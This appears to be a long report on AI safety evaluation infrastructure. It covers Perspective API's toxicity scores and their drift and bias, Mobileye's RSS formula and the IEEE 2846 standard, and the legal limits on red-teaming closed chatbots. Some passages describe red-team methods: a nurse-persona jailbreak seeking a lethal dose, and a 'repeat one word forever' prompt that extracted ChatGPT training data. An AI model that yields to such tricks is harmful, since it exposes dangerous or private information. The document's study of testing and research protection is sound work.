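To train the original toxicity model, Jigsaw asked crowd workers to rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation it came from, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the workers' instructions were looser than the public definition. Under that definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but the workers could label a comment toxic for either reason alone.

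Jigsaw later replaced the model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes training data of 38 million labelled records. These came from text that websites had sent to the service without opting out of storage. Jigsaw has kept both the data and the model private.

### How RealToxicityPrompts turned the score into a metric

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the test that brought Perspective into research on language models. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model under test receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations, and Perspective scores each one.

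With *N* prompts and *k* continuations of each, let *t*ᵢⱼ be the score of continuation *j* for prompt *i*. The two main metrics are

expected maximum toxicity = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ

toxicity probability = (number of prompts for which maxⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5) / *N*.

Here is a small example with four prompts and three continuations of each:

| Prompt | Scores | Highest score | At least one toxic continuation? |
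|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.30 | No |
| C | 0.20, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| D | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | No |

Expected maximum toxicity, the average of the highest scores, is 0.45. Toxicity probability is 2/4, or 50%, although only three of the 12 continuations (25%) are toxic.

With 25 continuations the difference is much larger. Gehman and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 50% for GPT-3 on non-toxic prompts. If each continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a 2.7% chance would produce that result, because 1 − 0.973²⁵ is about 0.50.

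The same arithmetic magnifies Perspective's errors. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would have a toxicity probability of about 22%. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's labels with their own and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents but only 80% on 100 texts written by GPT-2.

They also interpreted the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean only about a 16% chance in a collection where 2% of texts are toxic.

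### Adoption without a vote

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers, to filter training data in 29, and to measure toxicity in online discussions in another 50. In most of the rest, they tested Perspective itself or compared other classifiers with it.

Perspective was free, it typically returned a score in a tenth of a second, and Google and the *New York Times* backed it. Once several papers had used it, researchers also chose it so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. *GLaM* (2021), a Google report on a new language model, used RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective in the same way as two previous studies.

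Stanford's HELM project then included RealToxicityPrompts in a wider comparison. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) set out to standardise how researchers evaluate models, and covered 30 prominent ones.

Few safety tests are adopted this widely. *HELM Safety*, a later Stanford project by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, cites a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models. Kaiyom and colleagues also looked for published results on five safety benchmarks and found none for 13 of the 24 models they listed.

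No standards body had written the toxicity test down in one agreed form, so the details varied. HELM generated five continuations per prompt instead of 25. A model with a 2.7% chance of writing something toxic in each continuation could correctly be reported as having a "toxicity probability" of about 13% with five continuations or 50% with 25.

### The 2023 rescoring study

Jigsaw also changed the classifier from time to time. It had a mailing list for announcements but told users it could not announce every update. Users could not request an older version.

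In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how Perspective's scores had changed by rescoring old texts. They first rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, about two and a half years after its release. Because the sentences were the same, any difference in the results could only have come from the classifier.

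| RealToxicityPrompts | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% by these counts, although the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

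Many of the new scores were clearly better. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. A violent sentence with a strong swear word rose from 0.11 to 0.89. The updates were an improvement for newspapers moderating current comments, but they caused problems for researchers, because papers often copied a rival method's published score and compared it with a new score for their own.

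One example is UDDIA, a technique for making a language model less toxic. Rescoring it only months after publication lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. A new technique that scored 28% in 2023 would have appeared better than UDDIA if compared with the published figure, but worse if both were scored with the same version of Perspective.

In April 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective to rescore the text that 37 models had written for HELM. HELM had added models over time and kept their original scores, so its ranking mixed different versions of the classifier. After rescoring, the toxic fraction, which is the share of continuations that Perspective flags, changed for 13 models, and this changed the rank of 24. The toxic fraction of OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 0.107 to 0.090, and the model rose from 35th place to 23rd. An Anthropic model dropped five places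 although its toxic fraction only went from 0.093 to 0.095.

The ranking changed easily because many models had nearly equal scores. The least toxic models stayed near the top, so the ranking was still mostly reliable as a rough grouping. Several of these models came from Cohere, the company behind the laboratory where the researchers worked, but the researchers published their code and data for others to check.

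### Bias in the scores

Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, comments that mentioned gay people were often abusive, so the model learned to associate the word "gay" with abuse. Jigsaw's researchers disclosed the problem themselves. According to Rieder and Skop, the researchers tried to correct it by adding to the training data Wikipedia articles that used such words neutrally.

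*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cites later tests that put different identity terms into the same English sentences. For every term, the model scored a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one at least 96% of the time. The tests are good evidence about those terms, but they don't cover dialects or other languages.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective too often flags as toxic both African-American English and slurs that members of a group use among themselves. Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

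The choice of raters may explain some of these differences. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for other participants, with other factors held constant. Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, so outsiders can measure the biases but not trace them to a cause.

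When the same classifier filters a model's training data and scores its output, the scores can hide harm caused by the filtering. Google and DeepMind have used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. If the filter removes too much African-American English, the resulting model may understand it badly and rarely write it. Perspective would then give that model a good toxicity score, partly because the filter had wrongly removed harmless text.

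### The end of the service

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access and higher usage limits in February, and it will not help users move to another tool. It says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study from May, still relies on Perspective and reports a free limit of one request per second. At that rate, scoring the 2.5 million continuations from a full run of RealToxicityPrompts would take 29 days. A researcher limited to the free rate who started in early December could not finish before the shutdown.

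Hartmann and colleagues assessed the main alternatives:

| Alternative | Can researchers keep a copy? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes | It learned from Jigsaw's public competition data, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers only seven languages |
| OpenAI's moderation service | No | OpenAI can change the model without changing its name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Yes | The user supplies the definition of harm in a prompt, so two studies may measure different things |

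HELM Safety uses a language model instead of Perspective to grade answers in four of its five benchmarks, and the fifth uses multiple-choice questions. These tests cover a wider range of harm than rudeness, but their scores are not comparable with older Perspective results.

### What happens to published results

After the shutdown, readers will be able to check a toxicity result only with the data the researchers published. If they published the score of every continuation, anyone can recompute the averages and look for arithmetic mistakes. If they published only the continuations, readers can judge the text afresh but cannot confirm the scores Perspective gave it. If they published only a final figure, readers cannot check it.

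Nobody will be able to add a new model to an old ranking, because a developer could run the same prompts through it but would have to score the results with a different classifier.

A formal standard is less fragile than Perspective because people who have the document can still follow it if ISO withdraws it. Perspective's users had access only to a service that ran the method, not to the method itself. Because the classifier was a trade secret and no standards body had adopted it, Jigsaw had made no licensing promise like those made by owners of standard-essential patents. AILuminate's secret grader creates a similar dependence, although a consortium controls it instead of one company.

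### Was a free tool better than none?

Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* says that more than 1,000 partners used Perspective in 18 languages, and that Jigsaw publicly shared its evaluations, training data and benchmarks. The production data from 2022 remained private, but Jigsaw released large sets of labelled comments. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw disclosed so much. They also accept that Perspective beat academic models at detecting hate speech in realistic conditions, though it still did poorly.

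Human grading would have been expensive. At ten seconds each, 2.5 million continuations would take a person about 7,000 hours, and reading large amounts of abuse can harm graders. Before HELM, some prominent models had no test in common. A free classifier let small research groups make comparisons they could not otherwise have afforded.

This defence works well for a study that scores all its models at the same time, because the same version of the classifier scores every model, although its biases can still favour one model over another. The defence works badly for comparisons between papers from different years, which are a large part of what people want from a standard. Jigsaw could have avoided much of this problem by numbering its versions and keeping the old ones available.

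### Frozen versions, open weights and archived scores

Freezing a classifier makes results repeatable but also preserves its mistakes. A version frozen in 2020 would still flag the name Semen Padang as toxic and would miss slurs invented since. A better arrangement is to keep the old version for comparisons and release corrected versions alongside it. For rankings that grow over time, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model is added. If those scores have changed, the organisers should rescore every model. However, a frozen version that runs on a company's own computers still becomes unavailable when the company turns them off.

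Releasing the weights would solve that problem, because anyone could run the classifier indefinitely. The standard version of the 2022 model has about 102 million parameters and is small enough to run on a laptop. Secrecy gave Perspective little protection against developers tuning their models to score well, because they could already send it text and train on the scores. The usual objection to releasing a grader's weights is that developers could use them for such tuning, which is a serious concern for AILuminate. Explaining Perspective's biases would also require information about the training data and the raters.

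Archiving scores is the only one of the three remedies that outsiders could carry out themselves. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They released the scores with identifiers that let researchers find the original texts. Perspective gives no version number, so they recorded the time of each request.

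Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. They could also train an open model to imitate the archived scores, though it would copy their biases too. But the archive records the classifier as it was in 2026, so researchers cannot use it to confirm a score from 2020 or to get Perspective's score for a sentence that a model writes next year.

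Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model for each language, along with the instructions it gave to raters. A company can also hand over a tool instead of closing it, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to MLCommons. In its shutdown notice, Jigsaw offers neither a release nor a transfer.

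## A patented safety formula for automated cars and the IEEE standard

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for judging whether an automated car is driving safely, for example whether it keeps far enough behind the car in front. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems that became part of Intel in 2017, published the rules that year. Anyone can apply them on their own computer, so Mobileye could not withdraw RSS the way Jigsaw is closing Perspective API. But Mobileye claims intellectual property rights in RSS. In 2019 Intel brought RSS to IEEE, the engineers' association that writes standards, as a starting point for a standard on automated driving. IEEE's final standard does not require the RSS formula.

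### Why Mobileye wanted a formula

Crash rates are the most direct measure of a car's safety, but fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the rate for human drivers in the United States as about one fatal accident per million hours. A million hours without a fatal accident would not show that an automated car was as safe as a human driver, because a car with exactly the human rate would have a 37% chance of achieving the same record.

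The researchers thought the public would expect automated cars to be 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Testing for that on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour, and the testing would have to restart after any change to the driving software. Simulation is cheaper, but a simulator that correctly predicts the accident rate of one version of the software may be wrong about the next. The new version might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulated drivers might not react as real ones would.

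RSS is used to assess individual driving decisions instead. It turns five common-sense rules into formulas: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. A car that follows these rules is meant never to cause an accident, but it can still be in one, because on a busy motorway it cannot stop other cars from hitting it.

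### The minimum following distance

The formula for the first rule gives the smallest safe gap *d* between a car and the one in front:

*d* = *v*r × *ρ* + ½ × *a* × *ρ*² + (*v*r + *a* × *ρ*)² / (2 × *b*min) − *v*f² / (2 × *b*max),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- *v*r and *v*f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- *ρ*: the rear car's response time
- *a*: the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time
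- *b*min: the least the rear car will brake after that
- *b*max: the hardest the front car might brake

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it might while the rear car is still accelerating. During the response time the rear car travels *v*r × *ρ* + ½ × *a* × *ρ*² and reaches a speed of *v*r + *a* × *ρ*. A car braking steadily at *b* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*b*) before it stops, which gives the third term for the rear car and the fourth for the front car. The gap must cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances. Checking the gap once both cars have stopped is enough, because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the front car stays slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars stop.

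If the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must start braking at *b*min or harder within the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *b*max.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, *a* = 3 m/s² and *b*max = 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, the minimum gap is

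30 + 1.5 + 33²/8 − 30²/16 = 111 m.

If it brakes at 6 m/s² or more, the gap is

30 + 1.5 + 33²/12 − 30²/16 = 66 m.

Two companies could therefore both claim to follow RSS while one let its cars drive 45 metres closer to the vehicle ahead than the other did. A regulator that adopted the formula without specifying its parameter values would not have decided how safe the cars must be.

Larger gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If each car is 5 metres long, one lane carries about 930 cars an hour with gaps of 111 metres and about 1,520 with gaps of 66 metres. Smaller gaps leave less margin if an assumption is wrong. If the developer assumed that the front car would brake at no more than 8 m/s² but it brakes at 10, a rear car that starts 66 metres behind and otherwise behaves as the worst case assumes will hit it at about 42 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulation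 should set these values, because they determine what a driver may assume about everyone else on the road.

### Tests by outside researchers

Outsiders have checked RSS without Mobileye's software or data. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that the rules for following another car prevent collisions under the stated assumptions. The researchers also converted their model into code and ran it in a simulator to check whether the simulated cars behaved as predicted. The proof is strong evidence that the mathematics is right, but it cannot show that real drivers brake as gently as the developer assumes.

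RSS can also help find faults in a car's driving software. In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020), researchers generated 1,000 simulated driving tests and checked the car's behaviour against the rules. In test 131, the car was in the middle lane and broke the rules because of how it steered in relation to a car on its left. It was also very close to a car on its right, which someone watching for near misses might have mistaken for the cause of the violation.

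Researchers who apply RSS to real traffic have to choose values for its parameters. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied RSS to cars filmed by drones on German motorways. The researchers chose *b*min so that the minimum gap roughly matched a German rule of thumb, which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in kilometres per hour. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), their values give 53 metres and the rule of thumb gives 54. *SafeCast* (2025), a study on predicting traffic movement, instead estimated braking and acceleration limits from the past movements of nearby vehicles.

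German regulations allow developers to assume that a car in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², according to IEEE (2022). The table shows how much the minimum gap at 30 m/s depends on such assumptions. Acceleration and braking are in m/s².

| Values | *ρ* | *a* | *b*min | *b*max | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example above | 1 s | 3 | 4 | 8 | 111 m |
| Second example above | 1 s | 3 | 6 | 8 | 66 m |
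| Second example with the German limit | 1 s | 3 | 6 | 10 | 77 m |
| Study of German motorways | 0.6 s | 5 | 6 | 8 | 53 m |

An outsider with a drone can measure the gap between two cars but cannot tell from the gap alone whether the rear car follows RSS. A gap of 60 metres would break the rule in the first three rows and satisfy it in the last. The outsider also needs to know which values the company uses and whether the car can brake that hard on a wet road.

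These tests check the mathematics, the driving software and the choice of values, but do not measure how many crashes RSS prevents. Researchers are still extending RSS. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to cars that hand some driving functions to outside computers.

### Mobileye's dispute with Nvidia

In March 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia announced Safety Force Field, a mathematical model for keeping automated cars from causing collisions. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, who had co-written the RSS paper, accused Nvidia of copying. In *Innovation Requires Originality*, Shashua (2019) called the new model an inferior "close replica" of RSS and wrote that Nvidia had approached Mobileye in 2018 about working together on safety and had then backed out.

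Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv. Baumer (2019), in *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*, reports that Huang called Shashua "wrong in this matter". Huang said that both companies used mathematics to avoid accidents, but in different ways, and that the industry should encourage new ideas instead of trying to stop them.

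Shashua wrote that Mobileye had published all the mathematics because the safety of automated vehicles "should not be proprietary". That is hard to reconcile with his statement that Mobileye had "obtained intellectual property rights" to protect its investment.

Shashua did not name a patent or say that Nvidia had infringed one. Without a patent number, other developers could not tell from the editorial what to avoid. A product infringes a patent only if it contains every element of at least one of the numbered claims that define what the patent covers. A claim could not cover the distance formula by itself, but it might cover a car that measures the gap, compares it with the formula's result and then brakes. A rival that left out one of those steps, or replaced it with something different enough, could avoid infringing the claim even if it had borrowed the idea.

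### What IEEE adopted and what it left out

IEEE approved the standards project in late 2019 and named Jack Weast, an Intel engineer, to lead it. That December, Intel said it would contribute RSS as a starting point, in an announcement that the Edge AI and Vision Alliance reprinted as *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making*. Intel expected a first version within a year.

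The plan soon became less ambitious. By June 2020, IEEE (2020) had defined the scope as a minimum set of assumptions about other road users, with ways to verify conformance and one example model. Members had begun comparing RSS with Nvidia's model and others to see what the models had in common. Waymo and Uber, both working on automated cars, supplied the vice chair and the secretary.

IEEE (2022) published the standard that April as IEEE 2846-2022. It differs from Intel's original description in several ways:

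| Intel's announcement in 2019 | The standard published in 2022 |
|---|---|
| A formal mathematical model for a car's decisions | Assumptions that developers must consider when they build their own models |
| A test method and tools for assessing whether a car conforms | Suggested ways to check that a model considers the assumptions, with no pass mark |
| Room for local governments to adjust the model | Limits written as symbols, so that users supply the numbers |

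When one car follows another, for example, developers must consider that the front car will brake no harder than some maximum, which is *b*max in the RSS formula. IEEE therefore standardised some of the formula's inputs, but not their values or the formula itself.

IEEE described the standard in a January 2022 presentation as the only one with "a framework for acceptable risk". This somewhat overstates what the standard provides, because developers must still decide how much risk to accept. The evidence on road users also varies widely. In the 30 documents the working group reviewed, the highest pedestrian speeds ranged from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for people running at an intersection. The second figure is about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinter, and a car that always allowed for it would have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

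Leaving out the formula probably helped rivals agree on the standard. Weast told Fierce Electronics (*New safety standard governs self-driving cars*) that about 30 organisations, each with one vote, adopted it. They included Intel, Nvidia, Ford, Uber, Waymo and Zoox, a developer of automated taxis. Intel chaired the group but could not outvote the others, and a company with its own safety model had little reason to vote for a competitor's.

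According to *WG*, the IEEE working group's web page, the standard also does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car could apply good assumptions to every vehicle it detects and still hit one that its cameras missed.

IEEE has added to the standard without replacing it. IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, gives guidance on choosing values for the assumptions. An amendment, 2846a, covers lane changes and more kinds of road user. IEEE put the approved draft on sale in May (IEEE, 2026).

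Mobileye's influence on the group seems to have declined. IEEE (2022) announced in June 2022 that Weast had stepped down and that Francesca Favaro of Waymo was acting chair. Mobileye nevertheless wrote in its annual report for 2025 that IEEE 2846 is a working group "that we lead". In May 2026 the chair and secretary had email addresses at Waymo and Zoox, and the eight voting members included Nvidia but neither Mobileye nor Intel. The group also included four non-voting companies, which its status report does not name.

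### IEEE's letters of assurance

IEEE asks owners of essential patents for a written promise called a letter of assurance. Its policy resembles the one that ISO, IEC and ITU share but goes further in some respects. IEEE's *Standards Board Bylaws* set out the process:

1. People who help to write a standard must tell IEEE if they personally know that their employer may hold an essential patent.
2. IEEE asks the patent owner for a letter, but cannot force the owner to send one.
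3. The owner can promise never to enforce the patent against anyone who follows the standard. Alternatively, it can promise a licence to everyone who asks, either free or at a reasonable rate.
4. If the owner refuses or does not reply, IEEE refers the matter to its patent committee.

As under the shared policy, the promise is binding and passes to anyone who buys the patent. An owner who has promised licences also agrees not to seek a court order against a company willing to negotiate in good faith. The two sides can still go to court over the price.

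The bylaws limit what counts as a reasonable rate. Suppose a patented method is worth $2 per car to a manufacturer because it works better than the alternatives, but the manufacturer would pay $10 to be able to follow the standard. The rate should reflect only the $2, because the other $8 comes from the method's inclusion in the standard. But IEEE, like ISO, does not check the rates.

IEEE revised this policy in January 2023, after publishing the 2846 standard. The lawyers Luken and Tierney argue that the changes, though small, created needless uncertainty about court orders and reasonable rates.

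These promises probably do little for a company that wants to use RSS. IEEE treats a patent as essential to a standard only if, when it approved the standard, there was no feasible way to meet a normative clause (one that sets out what the standard specifies) without infringing the patent. IEEE 2846 lets developers choose their own safety model, so they could meet it without the RSS formula, and a patent on that formula would probably not be essential.

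Companies can therefore follow the standard without Mobileye's permission. But a company that chooses RSS would need its own agreement with Mobileye to use any patented part. A letter of assurance from Mobileye to IEEE would not remove that need unless it promised more than IEEE requires. IEEE posts the letters it accepts in a public register, which developers can check before they build anything.

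### Whether a patent can stop a test

A patent covers use as well as sale, so its owner can block some tests even if the tester sells nothing. US law exempts tests needed to get drugs and medical devices approved, but that exemption does not cover tests of cars or chatbots.

US courts also recognise a general exception for experiments, but they have made it very narrow. In *Madey v. Duke University*, the physicist John Madey sued Duke for continuing to use laboratory equipment covered by his patents after he left. In 2002 the federal appeals court for patent cases held that the exception covers only amusement, idle curiosity or purely philosophical inquiry. The court reasoned that research and teaching are a university's business, so Duke's non-profit status did not protect it.

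European laws have a broader exception for experiments. Germany, Britain and the agreement that set up Europe's Unified Patent Court all allow experiments that relate to the subject matter of a patented invention. German courts have applied this exception even when the experimenter had a commercial aim.

Whether the European exception covers the use of a safety metric depends on the purpose of the experiment. It probably covers a researcher who runs RSS to learn whether it prevents collisions, because the experiment studies the invention itself. A laboratory that uses RSS every day to grade other companies' cars is probably not covered, since it is using the invention as a tool to study the cars.

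Whether research infringes a patent also depends on how the patent's claims are worded. If a claim covers only a vehicle that brakes when the gap becomes too small, a researcher who calculates gaps from drone footage does not infringe it. But a claim on a method of analysing traffic by computer might cover the same research. Patents also apply country by country, so a US patent does not restrict a test carried out entirely in Germany.

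In an editorial, Shashua invited the industry to suggest improvements to RSS and spoke approvingly of the dozens of papers that had cited it. Mobileye would gain little by suing academics who study its method. But such an invitation gives weaker protection than a licence, and a commercial testing company would want written permission. A patent cannot prevent anyone from reading the method and publishing any flaws they find.

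### Patents on tests for language models

A company that invents a way to evaluate language models could also seek a patent, for example on a process that rewrites a harmful request until a chatbot answers it. US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and running an idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court that decided Madey's case rejected patents that only applied existing machine learning to a new kind of data. A patent on asking an ordinary language model to mark answers as safe or unsafe could fail for the same reason. A new technique that improves how the grading model itself works would have a stronger claim to a patent.

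In Europe, an invention must solve a technical problem to be patented. The European Patent Office does not normally regard sorting texts by their content as technical, which makes a grader of chatbot answers difficult to patent. A method that finds failures with much less computing power might qualify if the reduction came from how the computer works.

Testers cannot rule out every patent by searching, because patent offices normally publish applications only 18 months after the first filing. A search in December 2026 would miss most applications first filed since mid-2025, and many methods for testing AI agents are newer than that.

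Patent owners have similar difficulty enforcing their rights. They can buy a car and take it apart, but a laboratory that tests a chatbot privately may publish only a score. MLCommons, for instance, does not publish the attacks in its security benchmark, so an inventor could not easily tell whether it uses a patented one. A researcher who publishes the full method so that others can repeat the test gives a patent owner much better evidence of infringement.

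## Contracts, copyright law and independent testing of closed models

Most people can use a leading chatbot only through its developer's online service, because the developer keeps the model's weights private. Testers must therefore accept the developer's terms of service, which can forbid tests that patent and copyright law would allow. US copyright law also bans bypassing technical barriers, and that ban may cover some tests. US government evaluators negotiate waivers from developers, but few university researchers can do the same.

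### What a tester needs from the developer

An outsider who doubts a developer's reported violation rate needs several things that the developer controls:

| What the tester needs | Why | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to send thousands of harmful requests | Violations are rare, so a small sample gives an imprecise rate | Contract terms, usage limits, account suspension |
| The settings of the original test | Standing instructions, tools and filters can all change the score | Trade secrecy |
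| The same version of the model | An update may have made the model safer or less safe | Unannounced updates, withdrawal of old versions |
| The original answers and verdicts | Without them, nobody can recompute the score | Confidentiality |
| Sometimes the model's internals | They may show whether the model recognises a test | Trade secrecy, security rules |

Account suspension can stop a test before it finishes or bias its results. If a developer's monitoring system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of suspending the account after each harmful request, a tester would have about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 requests and about a 1 in 160,000 chance of completing 12,000, the number in AILuminate's official test. Real monitoring is not random, and the most dangerous requests are probably the most likely to trigger it. A tester who avoids those requests to protect the account may report a violation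 rate that is too low.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers give some outsiders special access, usually through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work. Some developers also set very short deadlines, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

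### What terms of service forbid

Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, users could not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", automatically extract output, or use output to develop competing models. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibited jailbreaking its models to get harmful answers unless Anthropic authorised it. Google's generative AI policy also prohibited bypassing safety filters, but allowed exceptions for purposes including education and science. Each company decided who qualified for an exception.

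Such terms prohibit much of what a red team does. A researcher who pretends to be a nurse to test whether a chatbot will reveal a lethal dose may break the same rule as someone who wants to use the answer. The ban on competing models can also affect testers. If a university trains a free grading program on a chatbot's answers, the chatbot's developer might argue that the program competes with its own moderation service.

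Some contracts directly restrict the publication of test results. In 2025, Google Cloud's terms let customers publish benchmark results only if the customers included everything needed to repeat the test and allowed Google to test their own products in return. The first condition is good scientific practice, but testers who rely on secret questions would have to reveal them to comply.

In the US, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids any term in a standard-form contract that stops individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. The Act would probably help a researcher who clicked "I accept", but not one who negotiated a confidentiality agreement. It also does not stop a company from closing an account because the tester broke another rule.

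### Safe harbours for researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal. Universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers, so that companies would not decide who tests their models.

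Longpre and colleagues based their case on company policies and researchers' experiences. Several developers already protected people who looked for conventional security holes, but often did not clearly extend that protection to research on harmful answers. In one case, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. This evidence shows that the risk is real, but not how many studies the terms have prevented, because researchers rarely publish anything about projects they give up.

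The main objection is that a developer cannot tell from a prompt whether its author is a researcher or a criminal, and criminals would claim to be researchers. Vetting people in advance largely answers this objection, but would exclude some capable testers without institutional backing. The promise would also not cover misuse, so a developer could still act against someone who used a dangerous answer to cause harm.

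*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared centre to pass reports to every affected company, since the same trick often works on several developers' models. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal passages of its training data by asking it to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

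The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, has since come closest to providing a safe harbour. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model and publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The developer can normally delay publication by up to 30 business days. But the promise covers only evaluators whom the developer has accepted to test its riskiest models, so having an account is not enough to qualify.

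Adoption elsewhere has been patchy. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling on developers and policymakers to create safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing. They wanted to protect only auditors who followed established best practice, and warned against a gap in which nobody would be liable for harm.

### Section 1201 of US copyright law

A developer's promise not to sue would also reduce testers' legal risk under Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as a program, even if nothing is copied. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act. If it treated each of 1,000 jailbreak prompts as a separate act, the minimum would be $200,000.

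It is doubtful that most jailbreaks violate this law. A person who steals a password to reach a model gets past an access control, but someone who logs in normally and types a misleading question already has permission to use the model and has only gotten it to produce an answer.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI red teaming requested one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour. The Justice Department supported protecting such research. The Copyright Office agreed that the research was important but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it.

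The Office's main reason was that the supporters had not shown that section 1201 was holding researchers back. Most of the obstacles they described came from terms of service and account suspensions, which an exemption would have left in place. The Office suggested that Congress and other agencies were better placed to deal with the problem.

This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because an exemption could still have reassured a university's lawyers. The existing exemption for good-faith security research may not cover a study of racist answers. The current exemptions run until October 2027, when the next set is due. To succeed then, supporters would need better evidence that section 1201 itself stopped a study, such as a case where the developer's terms allowed a test but the researcher's lawyers still advised against it.

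### The government's waivers

NIST's centre for evaluating advanced AI has a solution that most researchers lack. In slides for an advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed what the centre gets from its agreements with leading developers:

- access to models before and after release
- confidential sharing of results, to improve safeguards and test methods
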